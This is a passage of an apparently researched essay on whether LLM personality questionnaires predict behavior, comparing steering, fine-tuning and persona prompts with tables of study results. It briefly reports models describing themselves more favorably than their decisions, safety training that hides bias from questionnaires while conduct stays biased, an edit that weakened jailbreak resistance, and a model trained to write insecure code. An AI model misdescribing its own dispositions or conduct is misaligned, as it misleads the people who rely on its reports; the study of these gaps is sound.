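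*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) steers altruism itself, using a direction derived from the dictator game that also changes behavior in other games. As the first player in the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money by default, 43.2% with altruism steered up and 2.8% with it steered down. Contributions to a public good also rose and fell with the steering. Answers to three placebo questions barely changed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model produce larger numbers. This is better evidence of a common disposition than the effect of a prompt about generosity, but it only connects behavior across games and doesn't connect that behavior with self-reports.

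Generosity and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one dimension in a model. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism direction raised giving in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting the direction had weaker and less regular effects, and subtracting a lot increased giving. A questionnaire that scores selfish answers as the reverse of generous ones relies on a symmetry that this model did not have. At high strengths, the model's stated reasoning also sometimes disagreed with its final choice.

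### Internal features and social skills

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied behavior beyond money games. They used a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

For each Big Five trait, the researchers collected 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair begin with the same situation, such as comforting someone after a break-up, but one ends with a high-trait reaction and the other with a low-trait one. They looked for features that were active much more often in one set than in the other. The agreeableness feature, for example, was active in 202 of the high-trait sentences and 45 of the low-trait ones. The researchers then strengthened or weakened each candidate feature while the model answered open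 questions, and kept those that visibly changed the answers in line with the trait. Another model judged these changes first, followed by psychologists.

Zhang and colleagues tested one feature per trait in two ways. The first test measures how often the model chooses a high-trait option when asked for advice in everyday situations. The second, SocialEval, measures accuracy on questions about interpersonal abilities. The table gives percentages with and without the feature turned up.

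| Feature turned up | High-trait advice | Abilities that rose | Abilities that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 → 78 | Social warmth 50 → 51 | Creative skill 63 → 47; detail management 50 → 37 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 → 90 | Ethical competence 46 → 62; responsibility 57 → 62 | None of the 11 listed |
| Extraversion | 45 → 66 | Expressive skill 45 → 52; perspective-taking 51 → 54 | Impulse regulation 56 → 44; ethical competence 46 → 36 |
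| Neuroticism | 21 → 44 | Creative skill 63 → 72; social warmth 50 → 56 | Trust 61 → 46; responsibility 57 → 43 |
| Openness | 52 → 54 | Persuasive skill 46 → 52; expressive skill 45 → 48 | Responsibility 57 → 51; rule-following 56 → 49 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these gains and losses match findings about human personality. The match is good for conscientiousness, which is also associated with responsibility in people, and for the loss of trust and self-control with neuroticism. The match is poor for agreeableness, which they credit with improving anger management and ethical competence, because both scores stayed at baseline when they strengthened that feature. The scores are higher only in comparison with the weakened feature, which lowered anger management from 52% to 29%. They also name creative skill as the most notable improvement from openness, but it stayed at its baseline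 of 63% when they strengthened openness.

They also interpreted the results without having stated in advance which abilities should rise or fall. For instance, neuroticism raised social warmth, which they attribute to more emotionally expressive answers. A decrease would have fit the human literature at least as well.

Many of the changes are small in absolute terms, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. Judging from the reported percentages, artistic skill has 13 questions and organizational skill has 11. Extraversion's apparent gain in artistic skill, from 62% to 77%, therefore amounts to just two questions, and its gain in organizational skill to one.

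The openness results also raise doubts about whether the measured trait causes the changes in ability. Turning up the openness feature raised high-trait advice by only 2 percentage points, but several abilities changed by 6 or 7. Turning up agreeableness affected advice more but did not change the two abilities that Zhang and colleagues most closely associate with it. A feature can affect a skill directly without changing the trait score much.

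### The traits that nobody scored

A developer would also want to know how these edits affected the other traits, but none of the three studies measured this. Yeh and colleagues changed one trait at a time but measured only the money given. Ong and colleagues gave no questionnaire at all. Sakai and colleagues had baseline scores for all five traits but did not repeat the questionnaire after changing one. They also included the other four traits at their original levels in the prompt, which effectively instructed the model to keep those traits unchanged.

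Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring spillover. Their advice test covers all five traits, so scoring every trait for each of the five features would have given 25 scores, but they report only the five for the targeted traits. Their largest unexpected result was that ethical competence was 63% with extraversion turned down and 36% with it turned up, on about 70 questions. Without the other 20 scores, we can't tell whether the extraversion feature also made the model less agreeable or conscientious, or affected its ethical judgments in some other way.

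## Edits that change questionnaire answers more than conduct in situations

Developers who edit a model's trait often check the result with a questionnaire. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) edited the Big Five traits by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, and scored each edit in three ways.

The first score comes from an inventory, in which the model rates general statements such as "You are annoyed by others' mistakes" from very inaccurate to very accurate. The second comes from a situational test called TRAIT, in which the model gives one sentence of advice about a described event, such as losing one's keys before an important meeting, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the advice expresses the trait. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT because self-assessments may not show how a model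 behaves in real situations. For the third score, the model writes an essay and a classifier estimates the trait from the writing style. The style scores are the least trustworthy of the three because the classifier was right on only 61% of human test essays, when guessing between high and low would be right on about half.

### Fine-tuning on statements, tested with statements

The table mainly covers extraversion, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues discuss in most detail. They show the personality scores only in plots, so the table ranks the methods without giving the sizes of their effects.

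| Edit | Inventory | Situational test | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with example statements | Strong | Strong, but nearly every answer gets a 5 | Strong |
| Fine-tuning | Strong | Weaker | Weaker |
| Activation steering in a few middle layers | Behind prompts and fine-tuning | As good as the best prompt, or better | As good as the best prompt, or better |
| Activation steering in all layers | Poor | Poor | — |

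A developer who used only the inventory would therefore prefer fine-tuning to activation steering, while one who used only the situational test would prefer steering in the middle layers. But fine-tuning's success on the inventory is somewhat uncertain, because the main text describes it as strong for extraversion, while the appendix lists extraversion and agreeableness as its weak traits on the same inventory.

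Fine-tuning probably did well on the inventory because the training data resembled it. The personality data consist of statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things", each with a yes or no answer. A model can learn which statements an open-minded character accepts without learning how that character would handle a lost set of keys.

The results for emotions support this explanation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on neutral sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and the pattern reversed.

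| Edit toward an emotion | Picks the target emotion when asked how it feels | Expresses the emotion in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with example statements | 100% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning | 47% | 74% |
| Activation steering in two middle layers | 99% | 75% |
| Activation steering in all layers | 2% | 73% |

The steering data also affected the results. For the two middle layers, the researchers derived the steering direction from texts that began with an instruction to pretend to be a human feeling the emotion. When they removed that instruction, the self-report figure fell from 99% to 6%, and the free-text figure from 73% to 46%. A questionnaire can therefore overstate or understate an edit's effect, depending partly on how closely its items resemble the texts used to make the edit.

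### Described situations and actual conduct

A good score on a situational test would still not establish that an edit changed what a model does, because the test records only what the model writes about described situations. In one TRAIT item, a member of a group project isn't doing a fair share of the work. With agreeableness steered up, the model recommended a respectful talk, one-on-one or in the group. With agreeableness steered down, it recommended a private conversation with clear expectations, which is almost what the unsteered model had said. These answers don't show whether the same model, working as an agent with email access, would contact the colleague, do the work itself or report the problem to a manager.

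*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares self-reports with records of what agents did in real use, rather than in invented scenarios. It relies on behaviors that are stable within a model and distinguish it from other models.

A situation may also give a trait little chance to appear. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, created 500 chatbots with designed personalities to test the validity of self-report scales. According to Yang and colleagues, the relation in that study between a chatbot's self-report and the personality people perceived in it varied with the task. A weak relation could mean that a chatbot does not act on its assigned personality, or that the conversation gave it no chance to.

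### One facet, one decision

Yang and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in ActTraitBench by keeping only scenarios in which people's decisions reflected their self-reports. In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet (narrow component) of openness, the respondent is buying a plain office cup for 99 points. The respondent decides how many extra points, from 0 to 99, to pay for an artistic version that works no better.

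GPT-5.4 rates the decisions. On a sample of 200 responses, its ratings were within one level of the median of four human annotators 98.5% of the time. But a 4 from GPT-5.4 may not mean the same as a 4 on a questionnaire, so Yang and colleagues convert the ratings to questionnaire scores by rank. In a hypothetical example, if 60% of ratings for a scenario are below 4 and 85% are at or below 4, a rating of 4 becomes the average questionnaire score of people between the 60th and 85th percentiles on that facet.

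The gap is the squared difference between these converted scores and the self-reported ones, averaged over five traits and three runs. In the table, a positive difference means the self-report is higher than the decision score.

| Respondent | Gap | Conscientiousness difference | Neuroticism difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.170 | 1.53 | −1.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | 1.21 | −1.67 |
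| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 1.21 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 1.541 | 1.60 | −1.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.849 | 0.52 | −1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.749 | 0.30 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.654 | 0.76 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.591 | 0.32 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.574 | 0.81 | −1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 1.31 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.471 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| People | 0.445 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
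| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 0.67 | −0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.234 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.189 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Every model described itself as more conscientious than its decisions, and all but the smallest described themselves as less neurotic.

The human gap of 0.445 is a poor baseline for these gaps. Comparing people's average self-reports with their average decisions would give a gap of only about 0.01. Nearly all of the 0.445 comes from some individuals overstating a trait and others understating it. For MiniMax-M2.5, the same comparison accounts for 2.08 of the 2.170, so its gap is almost entirely a consistent misdescription. The calibration probably contributes to this contrast between people and the model, because it converts ratings to the scale of people's own questionnaire scores.

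### Correlations found only in the questionnaire

Yang and colleagues do not report correlations across models, but the scores they list for the 14 models are enough to calculate them.

| Pair of traits | Correlation between self-reports | Correlation between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.73 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.89 | 0.40 |

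Conscientiousness and neuroticism correlate at 0.40 in the models' decisions, whereas the self-report correlation of −0.89 would suggest that models making more conscientious decisions make less neurotic ones. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.17 to 0.77, so the decisions may show no correlation at all, but one close to −0.89 is very unlikely. The interval is probably too narrow, since nine of the models come from two families. Leaving out Qwen3-1.7B, whose scores stay near the midpoint, changes the self-report correlation only to −0.87 and the decision correlation to 0.27.

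The self-reports did not predict decisions on the same trait either. The correlations were 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for openness, −0.10 for agreeableness, −0.17 for extraversion and −0.42 for neuroticism. None was significant, and they averaged about zero. The self-reports probably correlate strongly with each other because some models describe themselves more favorably than others.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports a similar combination for sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure but need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. All three correlations have the sign that human studies predict, but they fall short of the roughly 0.48 needed for significance with 17 models.

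That study measured behavior through ordinary requests. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often gender-stereotyped words appeared. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured how much better off the areas suggested to white users were than those suggested to other users. Models with lower prejudice scores on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their recommendations.

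The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not. If they are right, safety training is an edit that changed questionnaire answers more than conduct. But they did not compare models before and after that training, and they used only one task for each kind of prejudice.

### A persona that reaches its target on paper

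In Han and colleagues' study, personas changed self-reports but barely affected conformity or card play. Yang and colleagues' scenarios match the traits more closely than those tasks do, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's questionnaire and scenario scores still differ by a large amount. The figures below are the scores' average distances, across the five traits, from the personas' targets of 4 (high) and 2 (low). The distances without a persona are calculated from the model's default scores.

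| | Self-report | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 4 without a persona | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Distance from 4 with high-trait personas | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Distance from 2 without a persona | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Distance from 2 with low-trait personas | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The low-trait personas moved both the inventory and decision scores much closer to the target. The high-trait personas closed 79% of the gap to the target on the inventory but only 8% in decisions.

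Suppose a developer gives this model a highly extraverted persona and wants to know whether it will also act more conscientiously. By default, the model's extraversion is 3.09 in self-reports and 2.97 in decisions. If extraversion follows the average pattern, the self-report rises by 0.79 × 0.91, or 0.72 points. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlate at 0.39 in Yang and colleagues' human sample. If the developer has only the inventory and assumes that both traits vary equally, they would predict that conscientious behavior rises by 0.39 × 0.72, or 0.28 points.

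But extraversion in decisions would have risen by only 0.08 × 1.03, or 0.08 points. For that rise, the same reasoning gives a spillover of 0.03. The forecast is about nine times too large even if the human correlation applies to the edit, which is doubtful.

The inventory can also understate a change in behavior. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rates its neuroticism at 2.11 by default, while its decisions score 3.40. With a low-neuroticism persona, the self-report could reach the target of 2 by falling only 0.11 points. The developer might conclude that the persona had done almost nothing, even if the model's decisions had become much calmer.

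Two features of the measurement may exaggerate the contrast. The distances don't indicate direction, so the 0.60 could include decisions that overshot the target of 4. The calibration also limits how extreme a decision score can be. Suppose people average 3.6 on a facet with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a fifth of them get the lowest rating in the scenario. The calibration converts that rating to the average questionnaire score of the bottom fifth, about 2.6. Even a model that always made the lowest-rated choice would miss a target of 2 by 0.6 points, while its questionnaire answers could reach it exactly.

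Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between models' self-descriptions and their decisions by linking the two. When seven models answered the questionnaire and made the decisions in the same conversation, the average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 account for most of the fall. In another experiment, 13 models stated their personality, identified the traits relevant to the situation and planned a consistent response before deciding, and their average gap fell by 21%. In a comparison on seven models, simply reminding them of their persona produced most of the same improvement, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly widened the gap. These prompts make decisions follow the self-description, so the smaller gap doesn't show that a questionnaire predicts what a model does without them.

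### Side effects outside the inventory

Some edits also changed behavior that no Big Five item covers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested their edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B for safety, fairness and privacy. Activation steering toward agreeableness made the model agree more with stereotypes, and steering toward conscientiousness reduced toxic language. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made the model less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. A prompt for openness made it more careful with private information.

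The side effects varied with the method as well as the trait, so even a reliable correlation between traits would not have been enough to predict them. Some may also be scoring errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that automatic scoring can misclassify a steered model's answer when it includes an explanation and the test requires only yes or no.

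## Steering risk-taking from inside the model

A questionnaire and a task are different prompts, and each may put the model in a different internal state. This could explain why Kocielnik and colleagues found only a weak link between stated intention and card play in separate conversations. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, they therefore steer the model's activations toward risk in the same way while it answers a questionnaire and while it plays a risk game, then compare the effects. If a single disposition toward risk shapes both the model's answers and its play, the steering should change both.

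### Building a direction and setting the dose

A steering direction is a list of numbers, one for each number in the activation it changes. To build a direction from descriptions of people, Kocielnik and colleagues run the model on texts about a risk-taker and matching texts about a cautious person. At each layer (a stage of the model's processing), they average the activations for each set of texts and subtract the cautious average from the risk-taker average. They then scale the difference to a length of 1.

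Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (4, 5) for the bold texts and (1, 1) for the cautious texts, the difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The same push could overwhelm one model and barely affect another, so the dose depends on how much a model's activations ordinarily vary. If h is an activation, v the direction and σ the standard deviation of ordinary activations along v, the steered activation is

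h′ = h + ασv.

α is the dose, which is 1 in the main experiments. If σ is 2 in the example, steering adds (1.2, 1.6). Kocielnik and colleagues add the direction at every word position in a band of middle layers. They recalculate σ for each task and questionnaire, so the dose is the same relative to normal variation in each setting.

They then run the model twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and call the difference between the two scores the swing. Scores are log-odds. If the probability that the model turns over more than half the cards is 50% when steered toward risk and 30% when steered toward caution, the log-odds are 0 and −0.85, and the swing is 0.85.

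Steering in any direction can change a model's answers a little, so Kocielnik and colleagues also steer each model with eight random directions at the same dose. They divide every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings to express it in control SDs. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the swing of 0.85 would be about 42 control SDs. An effect clears the control if its average is more than 3.5 control SDs from the random average, in the intended direction. Each average covers 20 conditions that vary an unrelated persona in the prompt, the band of layers, and details of how the researchers built the direction.

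### Four sources, two tasks and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues built directions with nine methods, which fall into four groups by the material they contrast.

| Source | Methods | What the researchers contrast | Example of the bold side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Instructions or intentions to take or avoid risk in the task | "Flip as many cards as possible to maximize gains" |
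| Own choices | 2 | Versions of the task in which the model would itself go far or stop early | No written description |
| Risk dispositions | 3 | Descriptions of bold and cautious people that never mention the task | "invests a big share of income in a speculative, high-volatility stock" |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality descriptions that never mention risk | "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable, and assertive" |

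The bold Big Five profile is high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits, a pattern that an earlier study found in people who take more risks.

One task is the Columbia Card Task, in the one-question form that Han and colleagues used. The other is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which the model states in advance how many times it will pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the model loses the money if its pumps reach that point. The score in both tasks is the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum.

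The first questionnaire is the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which never mentions risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combine its five trait scores into one, using the same profile of a risk-taker. The second, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so steering that merely made the model favor high numbers would raise the DOSPERT score. The Big Five Inventory has 16 reversed items, which partly protect its scores from this effect.

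The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. All four are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them and change their activations.

### Trait descriptions changed answers but not play

In the table, each count is out of all combinations of method, model and measure. Effects are medians in control SDs.

| Source | Behavior: cleared the control | Behavior: effect | Self-report: cleared the control | Self-report: effect |
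|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40, together with Big Five profiles | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 31 of 40, together with risk dispositions | 8.9 |

Directions built from trait descriptions usually made the models describe themselves as bolder, but they didn't change behavior more than the control did in any of 40 combinations. The directions built from the models' own choices affected behavior more than self-description. A developer who steered a model with a description of a cautious person and checked the result with a questionnaire could easily conclude that the model had become safer when its play hadn't changed.

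Task instructions are the only source that affected both self-report and behavior, but this partly reflects an average over two methods. One uses commands such as the one in the table, and the other uses statements based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, such as a stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy. In the median model, these statements changed self-report more than ten times as much as behavior, measured in log-odds. They also account for most of the very large effect on DOSPERT.

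Some of the changes in self-report may come from a preference for high numbers. A direction built only from instructions to choose large quantities changed the Big Five score about as much as some of the trait-based directions did. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 such cues from the directions, the trait-based ones kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report, so a preference for high numbers probably explains less than half of it.

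At doses up to eight times the usual level, the average behavioral effect of trait descriptions never exceeded 1.3 control SDs. A few individual combinations exceeded the threshold at high doses, but some of these effects were the opposite of what was intended. For example, at doses of 2 and above, two of the directions meant to increase risk-taking made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

The same texts did affect behavior when Kocielnik and colleagues used them as system prompts. They tested three of the trait descriptions in four models, and behavior moved toward risk in all 12 combinations, in the median case about 18% as far as self-report. For the description of a thrill-seeker, steering had only about 1% of the prompt's effect on behavior at the usual dose and 7% at the highest. The zero in 40 is therefore good evidence that trait-based steering is a poor way to change risk-taking,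 but it does not show that a trait description can never influence play. The prompt result is closer to that of Yang and colleagues, whose personas also changed decisions, though usually less than they changed self-reports.

### What the own-choice directions may represent

The own-choice directions have by far the largest effect on behavior, but they may not represent a willingness to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues build them for the card task by showing the model a set of boards that differ in the number of losing cards and the amounts a player can win or lose. They rank the boards by how many cards the model would turn over, then contrast the model's activations for the top half with those for the bottom half.

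A model would presumably turn over more cards on boards with few losing cards or large gains. The contrast between bold and cautious choices could therefore capture how favorable a board is, and steering along it could make the model treat a bad board as a good one. The model would then turn over more cards without becoming bolder, which would explain why the own-choice directions barely changed self-report. None of the 12 cues that Kocielnik and colleagues removed covers how favorable the board is. A stronger test would contrast bold and cautious choices on the same board, for instance with small changes in wording that lead the model to choose differently.

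### Directions that barely overlap

Kocielnik and colleagues next asked whether the directions that change behavior resemble those that change self-report. They compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal. When two directions are nearly orthogonal, adding one adds almost none of the other. Unrelated directions are expected to be nearly orthogonal, because the cosine between two random directions with 4,096 numbers each averages about 0.01 in absolute value.

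Directions that affect behavior were nearly orthogonal to those that affect self-report, while directions that affect the same measure overlapped much more, with an average cosine 0.41 higher. Two of the directions built from risk dispositions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.77 with each other. The grouping was clear in all four models, but the significance test adds little. There are only 21 ways to label two of the seven directions as behavioral and five as self-report, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

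Part of this pattern could come from where the researchers recorded the activations. For the own-choice directions, they used activations from the point where the model states its decision, but for most trait descriptions they used activations from neutral text. The prompt experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because it used no recorded activations and the methods still ranked similarly by how much they affected behavior relative to self-report (a rank correlation of 0.62).

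A low cosine doesn't prove that an effect is independent of the small overlap that remains. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by removing the overlap. If q is another direction of length 1, they subtract from v the part that lies along q:

v′ = v − (v · q)q.

In the two-number example, v is (0.6, 0.8). If q is (0, 1), the overlap v · q is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8q from v leaves v′ = (0.6, 0). The researchers then steer with v′ and compare its effect with that of v. If the two effects are the same, the effect of v did not depend on what v shared with q.

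Removing the self-report directions left 97% of the behavioral effect of task instructions and 92% of the effect of the model's own choices. Removing the behavioral directions from the task instructions left their effect on self-report almost unchanged, at 102% of its original size. The overlap between the two kinds of direction therefore contributes little to either effect. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that they could move self-reported risk-taking and behavior in opposite directions in all four models.

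### Wording and quantity cues

The task instructions changed both measures, an apparent exception to this separation. But they are partly instructions about quantity, because taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, and so giving a larger number. In all four models, the direction built from risk commands was closer to a direction built from "Always turn over many cards" than to the one built from intentions to seek gains. The quantity direction also changed card play about one and a half times as much as the risk command did.

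Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such cues, including quantities, numerals, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items. After they removed all 12 from the steering directions, the task-instruction directions kept 32% of their behavioral effect (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), and the own-choice directions kept 74%. Most of the loss for the task-instruction directions came from removing the quantity cues. Removing the rating format alone did not reduce their effect.

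The paper also gives a lower figure of 14%, which compares total effects, while the 32% averages the share kept by each direction and gives more weight to precise estimates. Suppose one direction has an effect of 10 and keeps 10% of it, while another has an effect of 2 and keeps 50%. The average share kept is 30%, but only 2 of the original 12 units remain, or 17%. On either calculation, what remained of the behavioral effect did not exceed the control at any dose.

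Removing a small overlap with the cues can greatly reduce a direction's effect. In one comparison, removing the cues shortened an instruction-based direction by only 5% but reduced its behavioral effect by 59%. If the original length is 1 and the remaining part has a length of 0.95, the removed part had a length of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. Assuming that effects add up, the removed part produced 59% of the effect and the rest produced 41%, so the model's choice was more than four times as sensitive, per unit of length, to the cues as to the rest of the direction.

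The removal may take away real risk-taking along with the cues, because turning over many cards is the risky act in the card task. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that quantity cues may be part of the intended strategy. The direction derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of its effect, so the removal doesn't disable every direction that raises the number of cards. But this doesn't show how much of the instructions' lost effect was a preference for large numbers and how much was a willingness to take risks. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model how many cards it will leave face-down, so that the risky answer is the small number.

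### Shared processing after the steering

Steering directions can be separate where researchers add them but still depend on the same later processing. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives an example from a larger model. Its five steering directions, including ones for autonomy and risk calibration, had cosines of at most 0.086 with one another, but steering with them changed behavior in much the same way.

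To look for such shared processing, Kocielnik and colleagues kept the steering direction and removed other directions from the model's activations at every layer and word position. This prevents the model from using those directions, even when steering would produce them in later layers.

| Effect of | Left after removing related directions from the steering direction | Left after removing them throughout the model |
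|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behavior | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behavior | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

The related directions in the table are those from other sources that affect the same measure. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the own-choice directions throughout the model, task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. They don't interpret this result, but it suggests that behavior and self-report share at least some processing.

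The researchers also removed the 12 cue directions throughout the model, which eliminated the effect of steering on self-report, whereas removing 12 random directions preserved 99% of the effect. The cue directions seem to be part of the processing that turns an internal change into a number on a scale, which both questionnaires and both tasks require. However, removing them also changed the answers of unsteered models, so the effect may have disappeared partly because the models became less able to give ratings. The shared processing could therefore be a general mechanism for producing numerical answers rather than one specific to risk.

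### From cards to balloons

If risk-taking were one behavioral trait, steering a model to turn over more cards should also make it pump the balloon more. Kocielnik and colleagues used two methods, one based on averages and one on a classifier, to build own-choice directions from each task, then tested each direction on both tasks. The effects below are in log-odds.

| Direction built from | Effect on cards | Effect on balloon |
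|---|---|---|
| Card choices, averages | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Card choices, classifier | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Balloon choices, averages | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Balloon choices, classifier | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The first direction multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the cards by about 2.3, but the odds of using more than half the pumps by only 1.13. Across all models and methods, the effect on the other task was 7% of the effect on the original task (95% CI 3% to 13%). The median effect on the original task was 42.1 control SDs, and 7% of that is about 2.9 control SDs, which is within the range of effects from random directions.

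A developer who edits a model this way and measures only its card play therefore can't predict how it will behave in the balloon task, even though psychologists classify both as tests of risk-taking. Averaging the two tasks into one risk score would make this worse, because a direction that strongly increased risk-taking in the card task but had no effect in the balloon task would still raise the average, and the developer might mistake this for a general increase in risk-taking.

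The 7% figure measures the effect of only one kind of edit, so it does not rule out a common trait. Unedited models that turn over more cards might still pump more, perhaps because training made them bolder in general. The method for building the directions also favors features specific to the card task, because it contrasts only boards from that task. If the directions mostly represent how favorable a board is, there is no reason to expect them to affect pumping in the balloon task. Building a direction from both tasks would be a fairer way to look for a shared disposition.

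People's behavior on different risk tasks is also only weakly correlated. According to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, behavioral measures of risk preference correlate at about 0.20 with one another, while questionnaire measures of general willingness to take risks correlate at 0.41. Correlations between different categories of measure are around 0.1 or lower. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* lists a general factor of risk preference in people and seven narrower factors, including one for choices among lotteries. The 0.20 describes differences between people, so it is not directly comparable with the 7%. Noise probably lowers the human correlation, since the behavioral measures have an average reliability of only 0.25. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 7%, because Kocielnik and colleagues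 calculate each score from the model's exact answer probabilities.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) report that the effects of steering carried over more broadly. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. From these choices they estimated the model's preference for each gamble, then used regression to find the activations that best predicted those preferences. Steering with the resulting directions changed the model's choices in four other gambles and its risk ratings for 150 everyday activities, such as bungee jumping. A direction built by contrasting words for risk and safety had little effect on the choices, which is consistent with the finding that trait descriptions fail to change behavior.

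The effects on choices and ratings may come from different directions, because Zhu and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer and used the layer with the largest effect on each measure (layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings). Picking the best layer also tends to exaggerate the effects. Their main comparisons are with other constructed directions instead of random ones. Rating an activity as less risky is a judgment about that activity, and it doesn't establish that the model would take more risks in another task.

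### Other traits, larger models and longer tasks

Even in people, questionnaire answers barely predict behavior in risk tasks. Cooperation may be different, since steering a model with Ong and colleagues' agreeableness direction did make it cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness is a more obvious reason to cooperate than extraversion is to turn over more cards.

The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are much less capable than current frontier models, whose developers do not give outside researchers access to activations. Self-descriptions and decisions might be more closely connected in larger models, but these experiments can't test that. Effect sizes also varied between the four models. In Qwen and OLMo, two of the trait-based directions barely changed DOSPERT scores or lowered them, and DOSPERT is the measure on which control SDs are least comparable between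 models.

Each behavioral score comes from a single decision made without writing out reasoning. An agent handling investments would make many decisions, see their results and reread its own plans, so a stated preference for caution could influence later steps. The balloon score has another weakness, because only about 4% of the model's probability was on valid numerical answers. The score describes how the model would divide its answers if it gave a bare number, which it rarely would.

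Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning a model on risky choices can change how it describes itself.

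## Training on risky choices and the self-descriptions that follow

Some experiments train a behavior first and find that self-report follows it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose consistently between risky and safe options, then asked the models to describe themselves. The training scenarios varied and did not label the risky option, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one of the questions, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the answer, "Risk-seeking". The conversation contained none of the model's earlier choices, so the model could not have answered by reading them.

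Betley and colleagues found the same with other behaviors. For example, a model they had trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure" (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

### Questions and scores in a replication

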